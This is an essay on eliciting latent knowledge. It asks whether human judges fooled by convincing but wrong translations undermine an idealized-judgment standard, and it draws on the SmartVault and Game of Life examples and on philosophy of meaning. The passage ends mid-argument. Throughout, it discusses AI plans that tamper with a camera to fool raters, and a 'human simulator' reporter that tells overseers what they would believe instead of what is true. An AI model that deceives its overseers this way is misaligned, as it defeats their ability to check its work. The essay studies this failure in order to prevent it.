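# Do fooled human judges undermine idealized judgment as the standard for correct AI translations?

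## The problem of judging an AI's translations

An AI system can work out facts about the world that its users cannot observe, and it may hold those facts in a form unlike any human concept. Before people can use such knowledge, something has to translate it into their terms, and someone has to decide whether the translation is right. One proposed standard counts a translation as correct if people would accept it under good conditions, after learning how the AI represents the world. But real people often accept explanations that are convincing and wrong. One response is that these mistakes are irrelevant to a standard based on ideal judges. Another is that the mistakes of real judges are what matter, because ideal judges don't exist and so can't supply verdicts for training an AI.

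Researchers call the underlying technical problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Latent knowledge is what a model's internal computation represents about the world but its ordinary outputs do not reveal. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC's announcement of the report described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training models under varying levels of oversight, still uses the report's terms to set out the problem.

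### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with a vast number of sensors and actuators. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the actuators, so an AI does it for them. The AI is built around a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show next. People rate these predicted videos, another model learns to predict the ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose video should get the highest rating.

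Nothing in this loop depends on the diamond itself. A plan that stops the thief, one that leaves a convincing fake, and one that feeds the camera a false picture all produce a video of a diamond on a pedestal. Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras and more attentive raters are worth having but don't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool them too.

The predictor must still contain the missing information in some sense, because it can't forecast what a hacked camera will show unless its computation somehow tracks the hack. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that learns to answer human questions from the predictor's internal state. If someone asked whether the diamond was still on the pedestal, an honest "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

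The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases that people find easy. A weak AI runs the vault, so that any theft or tampering is easy to see. Developers train the reporter to match people's answers in these cases, hoping it will still answer honestly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter learned to do in the easy cases, where at least two quite different procedures would fit the data.

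### Two reporters that agree until the judge is fooled

To describe these procedures, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, and probabilities allow inference from what one sees to what one doesn't. They use this simplification because a general training method ought at least to work here, though they don't think real minds or models are this tidy.

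A small example with invented variables and numbers shows the problem. The human's network has three yes-or-no variables: whether the diamond is in the room, whether someone has tampered with the camera, and whether the video shows a diamond. The video shows a diamond if the diamond is in the room or someone has tampered with the camera, and not otherwise. Before watching the video, the human assigns a 95% chance to the diamond being in the room and an independent 1% chance to tampering.

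The predictor's network has one variable for the matter at each position in the room, one for where the signal on the camera cable originates, and one for the video, but none for "diamond" or "tampering".

The *direct translator* is a reporter that maps the model's own understanding into human concepts. Here it needs a rule for each human variable, and it answers questions by applying these rules to the predictor's values. Under these rules, the diamond is in the room if the positions inside the room include a suitable lump of crystalline carbon, and someone has tampered with the camera if the cable signal comes from anywhere other than the camera's sensor.

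The *human simulator* is a reporter that outputs what a human judge would conclude from the visible evidence. It takes only the video from the predictor and applies the human's inference to it. If the video shows a diamond, the probability that the diamond is in the room is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.01), or about 99.95%, so its answer is yes.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond in the room? | Human simulator: is the diamond in the room? |
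|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a recording, then takes the diamond | A diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters score perfectly on the easy training cases in the first two rows. They differ only in the last row, which is the case people built the reporter for. Christiano and colleagues describe the difference as one between what the human "should believe" and what the human "would believe" on seeing the video.

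The same contrast appears as a pair of formulas in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a post that the 2021 report superseded. Write *q* for a question, ω for the observations, *s* for a history of events in human terms and *s*′ for a history in the AI's terms. *P* and *P*′ are the human's and the AI's beliefs, and *c* is the map from the AI's terms to the human's. Slightly simplified, the two reporters compute:

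- direct translator: Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | ω)))
- human simulator: Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | ω))

The second formula omits the map *c*. This is the main worry, because *c* could be very complicated to learn and the human simulator doesn't need it. In the post's example of a cat in a room, the intended map sends a real cat to "real cat" and a hacked camera to "hacked camera", whereas the indirect route through the video sends both to "real cat". If the hack changes slightly, so that a glitch becomes visible, the human simulator's answer flips although the state of the room has hardly changed.

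If people's answers were flawless, the two reporters would fit the training data equally well. Which one training produced would then depend on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data just as well. Flawed answers make the problem worse because the human simulator reproduces the flaws and so fits the data better than the honest reporter.

Giving the judge more evidence does not automatically close the gap between what the judge knows and what the AI knows. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem in the mathematics of causal diagrams. It describes a drone that streams both its camera feed and its LiDAR readings (laser distance measurements) to a human operator. The operator receives everything that the drone's AI receives but can't interpret the cloud of LiDAR points,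 so the AI may have a far better idea of the size and distance of nearby objects. In the paper, whether knowledge counts as "latent" depends on who is asking the questions.

They also distinguish honesty from truth. An honest system reports its beliefs accurately, even if those beliefs are mistaken. If the predictor wrongly computes that the diamond is safe, a direct translator will say that the diamond is safe, and that translation is correct.

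### When the AI's concepts are not ours

Anyone could write down the translation rules for the miniature vault. The hard cases involve *ontology mismatch*. An ontology is the set of concepts and variables a person or model uses to represent the world, and a mismatch arises when the model's ontology differs so much from ours that no simple rule connects them.

Christiano and colleagues describe several ways an AI's model of the world might differ from a person's. People might think in rigid bodies while an AI models the world as atoms, an example they find useful but don't expect to come true. An AI might forecast the course of a society from alien principles about memes, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues are most concerned about a messy mismatch, in which a person wouldn't recognise the model's internal variables as abstractions at either a higher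 or a lower level. In the worst case, the network that predicts best has no part that stands for "diamond", and a person given a copy of it could use it to label only the observations.

When concepts differ that much, some questions no longer have a right answer. If people blame the flu on miasma and the AI models viruses, it is unclear how the AI should answer when they ask whether there was miasma at a party. Christiano and colleagues avoid such cases by considering only *narrow* questions, which already mean something to the person asking and whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world.

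Their chair example illustrates a narrow question. Suppose an AI describes the world as fields in constant flux, and someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" Ordinarily the AI should answer yes, even though nothing in its own description stays the same. If somebody has swapped in a lookalike, yes is plainly the wrong answer, however exotic the method of the swap. By contrast, whether an object that an AI assembled from scratch counts as a strawberry is not a narrow question.

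Narrow questions are also about the outside world, such as whether the camera shows what is really in the room, and not about whether the AI is lying or what it is trying to do. Christiano and colleagues suspect that good answers to narrow questions might be enough for safety, since people who stay safe can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves. In the dispute about fooled judges, restricting the questions this way also means that a judge's mistake can't be blamed on vague wording. If the predictor's computation places the diamond in a thief's bag, a judge who accepts "the diamond is in the room" has accepted a bad translation on any reading of the words.

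### The idealized-judgment standard

When a model's ontology differs from a human's, the *idealized-judgment standard* counts a translation as correct if people would endorse it after learning the model's ontology under good conditions. A judge endorses an answer or explanation by accepting it as correct. The standard's name and wording are a reconstruction. Christiano and colleagues come close to the idea without adopting it as a definition, though for now they leave it to human judgment whether a model "really knew" better.

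The closest they come is a thought experiment. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the code, a computer that could run it and a way to view the result as video. Discovering the rules in that code unaided might have taken us tens of thousands of years. With the code, people might need only a few years to find which parts of it correspond to everyday objects. Once they found the right correspondence, it might be obvious, and understanding might, in the authors' words, "click into place". If people could recognise the true correspondence this way, their recognition might provide a signal for training a reporter. That possibility doesn't satisfy the authors, who want an account of how people would recognise the correct correspondence for any network, even if nobody ever has time to carry out the procedure.

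One proposal in *ELK Thought Dump*, an essay that relates ELK to philosophical theories of meaning and truth, defines the right answer to a question as the probability people would assign if they reasoned perfectly from their own beliefs and had the full record of the predictor's computation. The proposal is appealing because, by our own standards, no other reporter could be better than one that gave these answers. If another reporter were better and people could recognize this by thinking for long enough, the answers would already take its advice into account. The essay concedes that the proposal is a bit absurd, because it tells people to apply their best thinking without saying what that thinking is.

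The standard and the human simulator are easy to confuse because both refer to what a person would conclude. The human simulator uses the conclusion of someone who has watched the video, while the standard uses the judgment of someone who understands how the predictor represents the pedestal, the cable and everything else, and who assesses the translation using that understanding.

### Faithful and plausible

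Much of the evidence that people accept bad accounts of AI systems comes from research on explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. Here, "faithful" also applies to accurate accounts of what the model represents about the world.

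An explanation can have one of the two qualities and entirely lack the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its decisions about a text by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when its decision is right and random punctuation marks when its decision is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights don't reflect how the system reached any decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness to the reader as a third quality.

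Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in testing faithfulness. They argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation.

This does not carry straight over to the SmartVault, because a translation differs from an explanation. A translation reports what the model represents about the world, such as that the diamond is gone, while an explanation describes how the model arrived at an output, such as which parts of the video it relied on. A reporter could be right about the diamond and still give a false account of how the predictor worked that out. A perfectly faithful account of the predictor's steps could also be in terms that a reader could learn nothing about diamonds from. The two need different checks as well. In a test vault, somebody can open the door and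 look, which helps to check a translation if there is independent reason to think that the predictor got the case right. To check an explanation, researchers have to probe the model's computation itself.

An experiment in which readers fall for an unfaithful explanation does not directly show that they would fall for a false translation. Anyone who uses it as evidence for that has to argue that the same weakness causes both errors, for example because in both cases the judge sees fluent text but not the computation behind it.

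### The two positions

One view is that fooled judges are irrelevant to the standard. The standard defines a correct translation solely by the endorsement of people who have learned the model's ontology under good conditions. Someone who accepts "the diamond is safe" after watching a doctored video has not done that, so their acceptance does not count. The standard also explains why they were mistaken, since they would withdraw their acceptance if shown how the predictor represents the cable and the empty pedestal. A defender can therefore accept the results of every experiment on readers of AI reasoning and reply that the readers were in poor conditions. None of the works above states this view in full. It is a reconstruction, chiefly from the thought experiment about the aliens' code and the proposal in *ELK Thought Dump*.

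On the opposing view, a standard is useful for building an AI only if people can operationalize it, which means turning it into a procedure that can train, select or test a reporter. Any such procedure relies on the endorsements of a realizable judge: a person or group, with whatever training and tools, that someone could assemble within a feasible budget. Suppose that realizable judges make systematic errors, meaning errors that they share and that depend predictably on the case. Adding judges will not average these errors away, and training will favour a reporter that reproduces them. Even if the judges made no errors in training, the direct translator and the human simulator would score equally well. On this view, appealing to ideal judges therefore gives a developer no way to choose between the two. This position is also a reconstruction. Jacovi and Goldberg state part of it explicitly,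 but about explanations. The human simulator comes from Christiano and colleagues, who do not draw the pessimistic conclusion; in 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

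## Why a fooled judge need not refute the standard

The two positions are partly about different things, because a standard for translations has three uses. It can define what makes "the diamond is in the room" a right or wrong translation of what the predictor represents. It can supply training labels for thousands of cases, cheaply enough for a developer to train a reporter on them. And it can be used to test a finished reporter, or a recipe for training one, by looking for a case where it goes wrong.

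A standard can do one of these jobs well and be useless for another. For most of the twentieth century, doctors could confirm Alzheimer's disease only by examining brain tissue, usually after the patient's death. The examination settled who had had the disease and let researchers check how often clinics diagnosed it correctly, but it was no help in treating living patients. It was also how anyone knew that a doctor had misdiagnosed a patient, so a misdiagnosis didn't show that anything was wrong with the standard.

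The best case for ignoring fooled judges treats idealized judgment as a definition of correctness and promises nothing about labels.

### An actual mistake and a conditional claim

The argument is a reconstruction, though Christiano and colleagues supply most of the parts.

1. The standard makes correctness depend on a conditional: a translation is correct if people would endorse it after learning the model's ontology under good conditions.
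2. A guard at the SmartVault watches a doctored video and endorses "the diamond is in the room". The predictor's computation places the diamond in a thief's bag, so the translation is wrong.
3. The guard's mistake refutes the view that a translation is correct whenever an actual judge endorses it.
4. It would refute the conditional only if the guard would still endorse the answer after learning how the predictor represents the camera cable and the pedestal.
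5. Nothing about the mistake suggests this. The guard went wrong for lack of exactly the information that learning the ontology would have supplied.

So the mistake and the standard are compatible. Anyone who cites fooled judges against the standard also needs a standard that goes beyond actual endorsement. To call somebody fooled is to say that there was a right answer and they missed it, and if actual endorsement settled correctness, nobody could be fooled. But the critic's standard needn't be idealized judgment. A critic can hold that the right translation is the one that matches the world, and that what people would endorse, however well informed, is at best a sign of that.

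Step 5 is the weak point, because whether it holds depends on why the judge went wrong. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways an observer could miss an attack on the camera. In the first, the observer could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities if they looked, but they check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, and the attacker uses number 9. The observer could follow the plan if the attacker explained it. In the second, the attack corrupts the computer's memory through a fact about transistors that depends on physics no human understands. The observer could think about it indefinitely without suspecting anything.

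The transistor case shows that "good conditions" must include more than extra time and intelligence. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, the human whose answers the AI might copy is already an idealized reasoner, who updates on the evidence without a real person's lapses. A hacked camera still fools this reasoner, because they have only the human picture of the world to work with. The standard survives such cases only because it also requires people to learn the model's ontology.

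It would be much worse for the standard if people kept making a mistake after learning everything relevant, since that would bear directly on the conditional. A defender could still reply that the conditions can't have been good enough, but giving that reply every time risks defining good conditions as whichever ones produce the right verdict.

### What the human should believe

Christiano and colleagues draw a similar distinction between what the human should believe and what the human would believe on seeing the video. Tampering with the camera changes only what the human would believe.

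But their "should" doesn't come from endorsement. In a footnote they admit that they can't say precisely what the direct translator's rules ought to be, or even why anyone should expect such rules to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human's model both predict well because each corresponds somehow to reality. A correct translation then goes from the predictor's model to reality, and from reality to the human's model. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* similarly suggests translating through an unobserved real world that lies behind both models, instead of through the observations.

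This supports only half of the irrelevance argument. If correctness depends on correspondence to reality, an observer's error can't change the right answer, but informed endorsement isn't what makes it right either. A defender of the idealized-judgment standard needs another claim, perhaps that people who understood both correspondences would endorse the translation that combines them.

### Human judgment as referee

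Christiano and colleagues do give human judgment an official role in testing. Their research method is a game in which a builder proposes a way to train a reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world where that training produces a bad one. To win, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows this. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of "knows" and don't really expect one until somebody has solved the problem. Until then, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment."

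Christiano and colleagues give a list of informal signs that a model knows something, instead of a definition of knowledge. Suppose a reporter says that the diamond is in the room when it is gone, and we want to tell whether the model knows it is gone. The diamond's location should be a plain matter of fact, with effects that people roughly understand. The model should be able to predict how people talk about diamonds and thefts. Some feature of its computation should reliably track where the diamond is and thereby improve the model's predictions. In this case, that feature should also make the predictions fit a world without the diamond much better than one where it is still there. Christiano and colleagues treat these signs as strong evidence of knowledge, not as necessary conditions, and they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary case.

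None of the signs depends on whether somebody watching the video accepts the reporter's answer. The people who referee the game judge from a description of the whole case, including the theft, rather than from the video, so ordinary people can be sure that a reporter has failed even where any guard would have believed it. Nobody counts the guard's approval in the reporter's favor. This is probably the best support for the irrelevance argument in any of these works, because the researchers are using the distinction and not just asserting it.

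However, their confidence depends on information that isn't available outside the game. The breaker made up the case and could say where the diamond was, whereas a trained network comes with no such description. Christiano and colleagues call their reliance on judgment unsatisfying, but they think it does little harm for now because the existing proposals fail so plainly that nobody needs to argue about what the model knew.

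### Two boards with the same count

Christiano and colleagues restate their arguments in John Conway's Game of Life to show that the arguments still hold when stated more precisely. The game is played on a grid of cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three comes alive. All other cells are dead at the next step.

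This world consists only of cells. The predictor works with whole histories of the board, cell by cell, but the people never see individual cells. They see only the number of live cells in each patch of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they have worked out a list of objects from how these counts change. Object A has four cells and stays still, B has three and moves back and forth, and D has five and moves diagonally. Two catch-all categories, "Active" and "Stable", cover anything more confusing.

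Christiano and colleagues stipulate that each familiar object is a precise pattern of cells. They don't give a pair of histories that an observer would confuse, but it is easy to build one. Let A be the *block*, four live cells in a square. Another pattern, the *tub*, also has four live cells, arranged around an empty centre:

```
   block            tub

. . . . .        . . . . .
. # # . .        . . # . .
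. # # . .        . # . # .
. . . . .        . . # . .
. . . . .        . . . . .
```

Both patterns last forever. Each cell of the block has three live neighbours and each cell of the tub has two, so all of them survive. The dead cells around either pattern have at most two live neighbours, and the tub's empty centre has four, so nothing new comes alive.

Suppose each pattern sits on an otherwise empty board, so the observers get a count of 4 at every step in both histories. The right answer to whether the patch contains an A is yes for the block and no for the tub, which the observers' own scheme would class as "Stable". If their model of the world attributes 98% of steady fours to As, they will reason faultlessly and answer "almost certainly" in both histories, but they will be wrong about the tub. Their error doesn't change the pattern on the board or the rule that matches A with the block.

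An earlier post, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, shows how such an error could do harm. The people see a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, updated only once every hundred million steps, in which each pixel gives the count for a square ten million cells on a side. To find out whether an area is empty, they send a glider, a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally, through it. The glider's journey stands for human deliberation, and churning matter, which the post calls soup, could knock it off course. To protect the glider, the people build thick walls of dense, unchanging cells around it. An adversary then turns a stretch of wall into soup that regulates its own counts, so the picture looks the same and the people believe that the deliberation went well. According to the post, the AI should report soup, even though the people would infer from the counts that the wall is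 intact.

### What the example takes for granted

The rule that matches A with the block is stipulated. In Christiano and colleagues' code, it is a function that takes an object's name and returns a pattern of cells, and nobody in the example endorses it. The two boards therefore show that an observer's error doesn't change the right answer once something else has fixed it, but they don't show that informed endorsement could fix it. A defender of the standard has to add that people who learned the rules and saw the board would match A with the block. That seems very plausible for four cells in a square, but a similar claim about a network with trillions of parameters seems much less certain.

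The example also needs an assumption about the predictor, since a correct translation reports what the predictor represents. If the predictor had only the same counts, it couldn't distinguish a block from a tub either, and an honest reporter would give the same probability of an A in both histories. The predictor needs extra information, which exact knowledge of the rules can sometimes supply. If the count on an otherwise empty board goes from 3 to 4, three cells in an L must have closed up into a block. Somebody who knew only the list of objects couldn't work that out. For the tub, we can suppose that the predictor has information about how the board started. In the SmartVault, the planned actions supply the extra information, because the predictor can compute their effects and people can't.

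*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* also places its observers outside the board, whereas real people and cameras are part of the world they observe. The paper leaves this out on the grounds that including it would make the problem harder. Including it might make things much harder for the idealized-judgment standard, because whatever tampered with the camera could also tamper with the people learning the ontology.

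We rarely have a function that returns the pattern behind a real concept, but the right answer can still differ from what observers conclude. Christiano and colleagues suppose that ten guests fall ill after a party and that people can explain such clusters only by miasma. Their intuition is that the AI should say miasma was present, because the word describes something real behind the clusters. If a bioterrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list, people might well blame miasma again, but the AI should not agree. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy and would never base a counterexample on miasma. Still, observers can misapply their own word even when it belongs to a false theory.

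### Clicking into place

A defender of the standard still has to explain how people who had studied a model would recognize the right translation. Christiano and colleagues face the same question after considering a scheme in which people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, since that model may not include diamonds or robbers. They answer, as in the story of the aliens' code, that the true correspondence might "click into place".

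Christiano and colleagues present this as a hope. One reason for doubt is that a wrong correspondence might also seem to fit. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* concedes that it may be hard to tell which of its two maps for the cat and the hacked camera is correct from that case alone. The post therefore proposes making a small change, such as rotating the camera slightly, and checking that the translation changes to match. This test requires knowing what "rotate the camera slightly" amounts to inside the AI's own model, and the post finds no good way to learn that without relying on the observations.

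Another doubt comes from Christiano and colleagues' discussion of interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. They warn that when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of those workings, a reporter can easily make up the structure that researchers are looking for. Unlike the guard, these researchers can inspect the whole network. If an invented structure still convinced them, their mistake would be much closer to the kind that counts against the standard. A defender would have to argue that inspecting a network isn't the same as learning its ontology, and explain what else learning it involves.

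Christiano and colleagues ask for a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence in any network, and doubts like these are a reason to want one.

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* shows what such a description might look like in a very small case. Scientists watch the Game of Life through two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. The second sensor fires 100 steps after the first about a hundred times as often as it would by chance. The scientists guess that an object travels between the sensors and call it a glider, without knowing what it is made of. They then train a model to predict the readings and find, inside the model, an explanation for the pattern. The explanation is that a certain arrangement of five cells sometimes appears and slides unobstructed from one sensor to the other.

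The scientists could read this explanation, understand it, and conclude that the five cells are the glider. The post objects that "a lot of work is being done by that slippery word" *understand*, and asks for a precise, automatic test. Here the test checks whether the five cells appeared and nothing got in their way. If one glider passes the first sensor and a different glider passes the second, the readings look the same as if a single glider had travelled between them, but this case doesn't pass the test.

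The test is so precise that it would probably reject some good gliders, those produced by structures in the Game of Life called glider guns. It would reject them because the explanation includes the gliders forming at random at the start. Somebody who understood what a glider was wouldn't make that mistake. The Alignment Research Center suggests fixing this by looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, but isn't sure that it will work.

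### Describing a procedure and running it

For Christiano and colleagues, it is enough that a team of people, perhaps with AI assistance, could run the procedure given enough time. Mathematicians often specify procedures that nobody will carry out. For example, one way to count the primes below 10^100 is to check each number in turn for divisors and keep a tally. No computer will ever finish, but the description is still valuable because people can prove things about the result. Explicit versions of the prime number theorem show that the count is about 4.4 × 10^97.

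Defining a quantity as "the number that a sufficiently wise mathematician would give" may well pick out the right number, but it gives nobody anything to prove. Defining a correct translation as "whatever people would endorse after learning the ontology" has the same problem until somebody specifies what those people do while they are learning, an objection that *ELK Thought Dump* raises against its own proposal. If the procedure were specified, a developer could at least try to show that some training method that uses few resources leads to the reporter the procedure would select.

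How much of this a defender needs depends on how the standard is used. Defining correctness requires only that people could describe the procedure, and some philosophers would require less. Supplying labels requires someone to run the procedure, or one that takes less work and reliably agrees with it. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the predictor, and a procedure that took a team several years for each network would be far too slow to label its training data. Testing is less demanding. A breaker can apply a described procedure on paper to an invented case, and a developer might conceivably run it once on a finished reporter, if "a few years" is the right estimate and the developer is willing to wait that long.

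The irrelevance argument therefore seems right about how to define correctness, since the guard's "yes" is no evidence of which translation is correct. But if the guard also labels the data, that "yes" goes into the training set. And a correspondence that people could recognise in principle does not give us a reporter in practice. Christiano and colleagues say that it effectively puts them "back to square one", with people looking at a network that makes great predictions and a search for a reporter that may still find a human simulator.

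## Whether the ideal judge can be specified without circularity

To run such a procedure, a developer would first have to know who counts as an ideal judge. The idealized-judgment standard refers to people who have learned the model's ontology under good conditions, and a defender of the standard can define this group loosely or concretely.

On a loose reading, an ideal judge is someone who understands the ontology and isn't under any illusion. Suppose a team studies the SmartVault's predictor for a year and then accepts "the diamond is in the room", although the predictor's computation represents the diamond as being in a thief's bag. A defender of the standard can reply that the team was evidently under an illusion, so its verdict doesn't count. This reply works for any team and any mistake, so no experiment could count against the standard. The developer can't use the standard either,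 because they can only check whether a team qualifies by comparing its verdicts with the correct translations, and if they had those, they wouldn't need the team.

We could define the ideal judge concretely, using conditions that anyone can check. For example, the judges might be five engineers who have spent a year with the network and a named set of tools, and who can predict the effects of 95% of the edits an examiner makes to it. A developer could assemble that team. But researchers could also give the team a false translation of a network whose representations the researchers already knew. If the engineers endorsed the translation, this version of the standard would be wrong.

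So the defender has to choose between a standard that no evidence could refute and one that evidence of fooled judges might refute. This dilemma is a reconstruction, but philosophers have argued about very similar ones for decades, mostly about truth and the meaning of words.

### "Whatever it takes"

Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, examines Hilary Putnam's former view that a true statement is one that people could justify under good enough conditions. For "There is a chair in my study", Putnam's good conditions were being in the study and looking, with the lights on, working eyes and a clear head, free of drugs and hypnosis. Wright points out that if "good enough" only means having whatever it takes to get the facts right, the view places no constraint on truth, and even someone who thought truth had nothing to do with human judgment could accept it. Wright therefore asks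 for a constructive specification, one that builds on our ordinary idea of what it takes to judge the matter well.

Wright thinks the ideal judge of colour can be specified without circularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* lists his conditions for judging a surface's colour. The surface should be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer should be attentive, have normal eyesight and understand the colour word. Someone can check all these conditions without knowing what colour the surface is.

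Wright makes that last point a separate requirement. The conditions must not presuppose the facts the judgment is meant to settle, though they may presuppose the concept. An observer has to understand "blue" to judge whether something is blue, but understanding the word doesn't tell anyone the colour of a particular surface, so this circularity is harmless.

Requiring a judge of translations to understand "diamond" is harmless in the same way. Requiring the judge to have learned the model's ontology is harder to assess. To learn what one of the predictor's variables represents, people have to connect it with something they already understand, and a correct connection is already a translation. If "learned" means "learned correctly", the standard defines a correct translation in terms of people who already have one. Requiring a year of study and a test on edits instead avoids this circularity,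 because an examiner can mark the test without knowing which translations are correct.

*ELK Thought Dump* describes a similar circularity in a more technical setting. It considers building a large probability model that covers the predictor's whole computation, its training and the possible states of the outside world. One would translate by feeding in a record of the predictor's computation and reading off the probability that the diamond is in the room. But the predictor may describe the world in quite alien terms, so the large model would already have to assign a probability to "the diamond is in the room" in worlds that fit an alien description. *ELK Thought Dump* concedes that somebody would have to solve a translation problem before the model could translate anything.

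### Mistakes that everybody would make

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asks what makes it true that somebody means addition by "+". One answer is that people mean addition if they are disposed to give the sum when asked. Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite, whereas addition covers infinitely many cases, and that people are disposed to make mistakes. Somebody who means addition should answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, but a tired person might give a different answer and still mean addition.

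The idealized-judgment standard is similar, since it uses what people would be disposed to endorse to settle how to translate the predictor's variables. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989) develops the point about mistakes with an example that applies directly to fooled judges. On a dark enough night, someone who means horse by "horse" will also apply the word to a horsey-looking cow. If a word meant whatever its user was disposed to apply it to, "horse" would mean "horse or cow", and nobody could misapply it.

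Asking the whole community doesn't help. Boghossian writes that if the cow can fool one person, it could also fool 17,000 others just like them, because poor light and good disguises have predictable effects on similar minds. The resulting errors are systematic in the sense that matters for training a reporter.

The natural fix is to count only what people would say under optimal conditions, in which they can't make mistakes. Kripke dismisses this proposal briefly, but Boghossian thinks it deserves a proper argument against it and tries to supply one. The conditions would have to exclude every error, and a theorist would have to state them without using notions like meaning or belief, because the theory is meant to explain those notions.

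Boghossian argues that nobody can specify conditions that rule out mistakes without presupposing an account of meaning, because what people conclude depends on what else they believe. Suppose Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and takes it for a magpie. He might think magpies look like that, or that there are no other birds nearby. He might even believe whatever the Pope says and believe that the Pope has called this bird a magpie. The list of beliefs that could mislead him has no end. To exclude them all, a theorist would have to say what makes a state of Neil's brain a belief with a particular content, and anyone who could say that would already have the theory of meaning.

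Not all of this applies to translating an AI's knowledge, because Boghossian is arguing against theories that reduce all meaning to something else. Defenders of the idealized-judgment standard can take the meaning of human words for granted, since they only need to explain how to express the predictor's knowledge in those words. They may therefore talk about what the judges believe, and could require, for example, that no judge trusts the camera merely because a colleague vouched for it.

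The endless list is still a problem, because a concrete list of conditions excludes only the sources of error that somebody has thought of. People who have studied a network for a year also rely on background beliefs, perhaps about which variables matter or how far to trust a tool, and any of these might lead them to conclude wrongly that the diamond is on its pedestal.

Boghossian also doubts that any conditions could guarantee correct judgments about a wholly objective property, such as shape, because its nature doesn't depend on anyone's abilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright similarly thinks that careful looking in normal conditions settles a thing's colour but not its shape. Whether something is roughly square depends on what correct measurement of its sides and angles would show. Experience shows that careful looking usually agrees with the measurements,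 so looking detects squareness but doesn't determine it.

The location of a diamond is much more like a shape than a colour, since somebody can open the vault and check. What the predictor represents also seems to be like a shape, because researchers can change a variable and see what happens to the predicted video. If that's right, endorsement by well-placed judges is evidence, perhaps very good evidence, that a translation is correct, but it doesn't make the translation correct. How good that evidence is under given conditions is then an empirical question.

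### When learning changes the answer

A red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. Suppose we define "the chameleon is red" as "people would judge it to be red if they saw it in good light". If somebody turned on the light, the chameleon would turn green to match the carpet. People would then judge it to be green, so by this definition it isn't red now, even though it is. In a 1978 paper, Robert Shope called this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy, which is defining a fact by what would happen under some condition when meeting that condition would change the fact.

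Some statements about the SmartVault's staff raise the same problem as the chameleon. "Nobody here understands how the predictor represents the camera cable" may be true today, but people would reject it after learning the ontology, because by then it would be false. A standard that relied on their later judgment would count the statement as false today.

Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, describe a case that they think is a problem for every definition of this form. Consider the statement "conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true". If conditions were ideal for judging *that* statement, it would be true, and ideal judges would believe it. So the definition makes the statement true even if nobody is ever in such conditions. It would be true even in a universe without people, which is absurd. Brogaard and Salerno conclude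 that defining truth by what ideal judges would believe implies that there must always be somebody to do the judging. Their argument doesn't depend on any particular account of what makes conditions ideal.

Wright avoids the fallacy by moving the condition to the front. Write *P* for a statement and *C* for the good conditions:

- simple form: *P* is true if and only if (if *C* held, people would believe *P*)
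- provisional form: if *C* held, then (*P* would be true if and only if people believed *P*)

The provisional form gives the right result for the chameleon. In good light it would be green and people would judge it green, but nothing follows about its colour in the dark.

That gap would be a serious drawback for a developer, who wants to know what is happening in the vault tonight, before anybody has learned the predictor's ontology. The developer can fill it only where learning the ontology wouldn't change the facts. The diamond's location meets this condition, because a team could study a stored copy of the predictor's computation in another building without changing where the diamond was on the night of the theft. So most questions about diamonds and cameras seem safe from the conditional fallacy, and the ones at risk are mainly about the judges themselves.

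A change in the judges' concepts is more worrying. None of the works above applies Shope's point in this way, so this example is invented. Suppose the predictor has a variable that is on whenever the vault's sensors will keep registering a diamond, whether the stone is real or a very good replica. Researchers who work with the network for a year find the variable so useful that they get used to calling it "the diamond". Then a thief swaps in a replica. The researchers see that the variable is on and endorse "the diamond is in the room".

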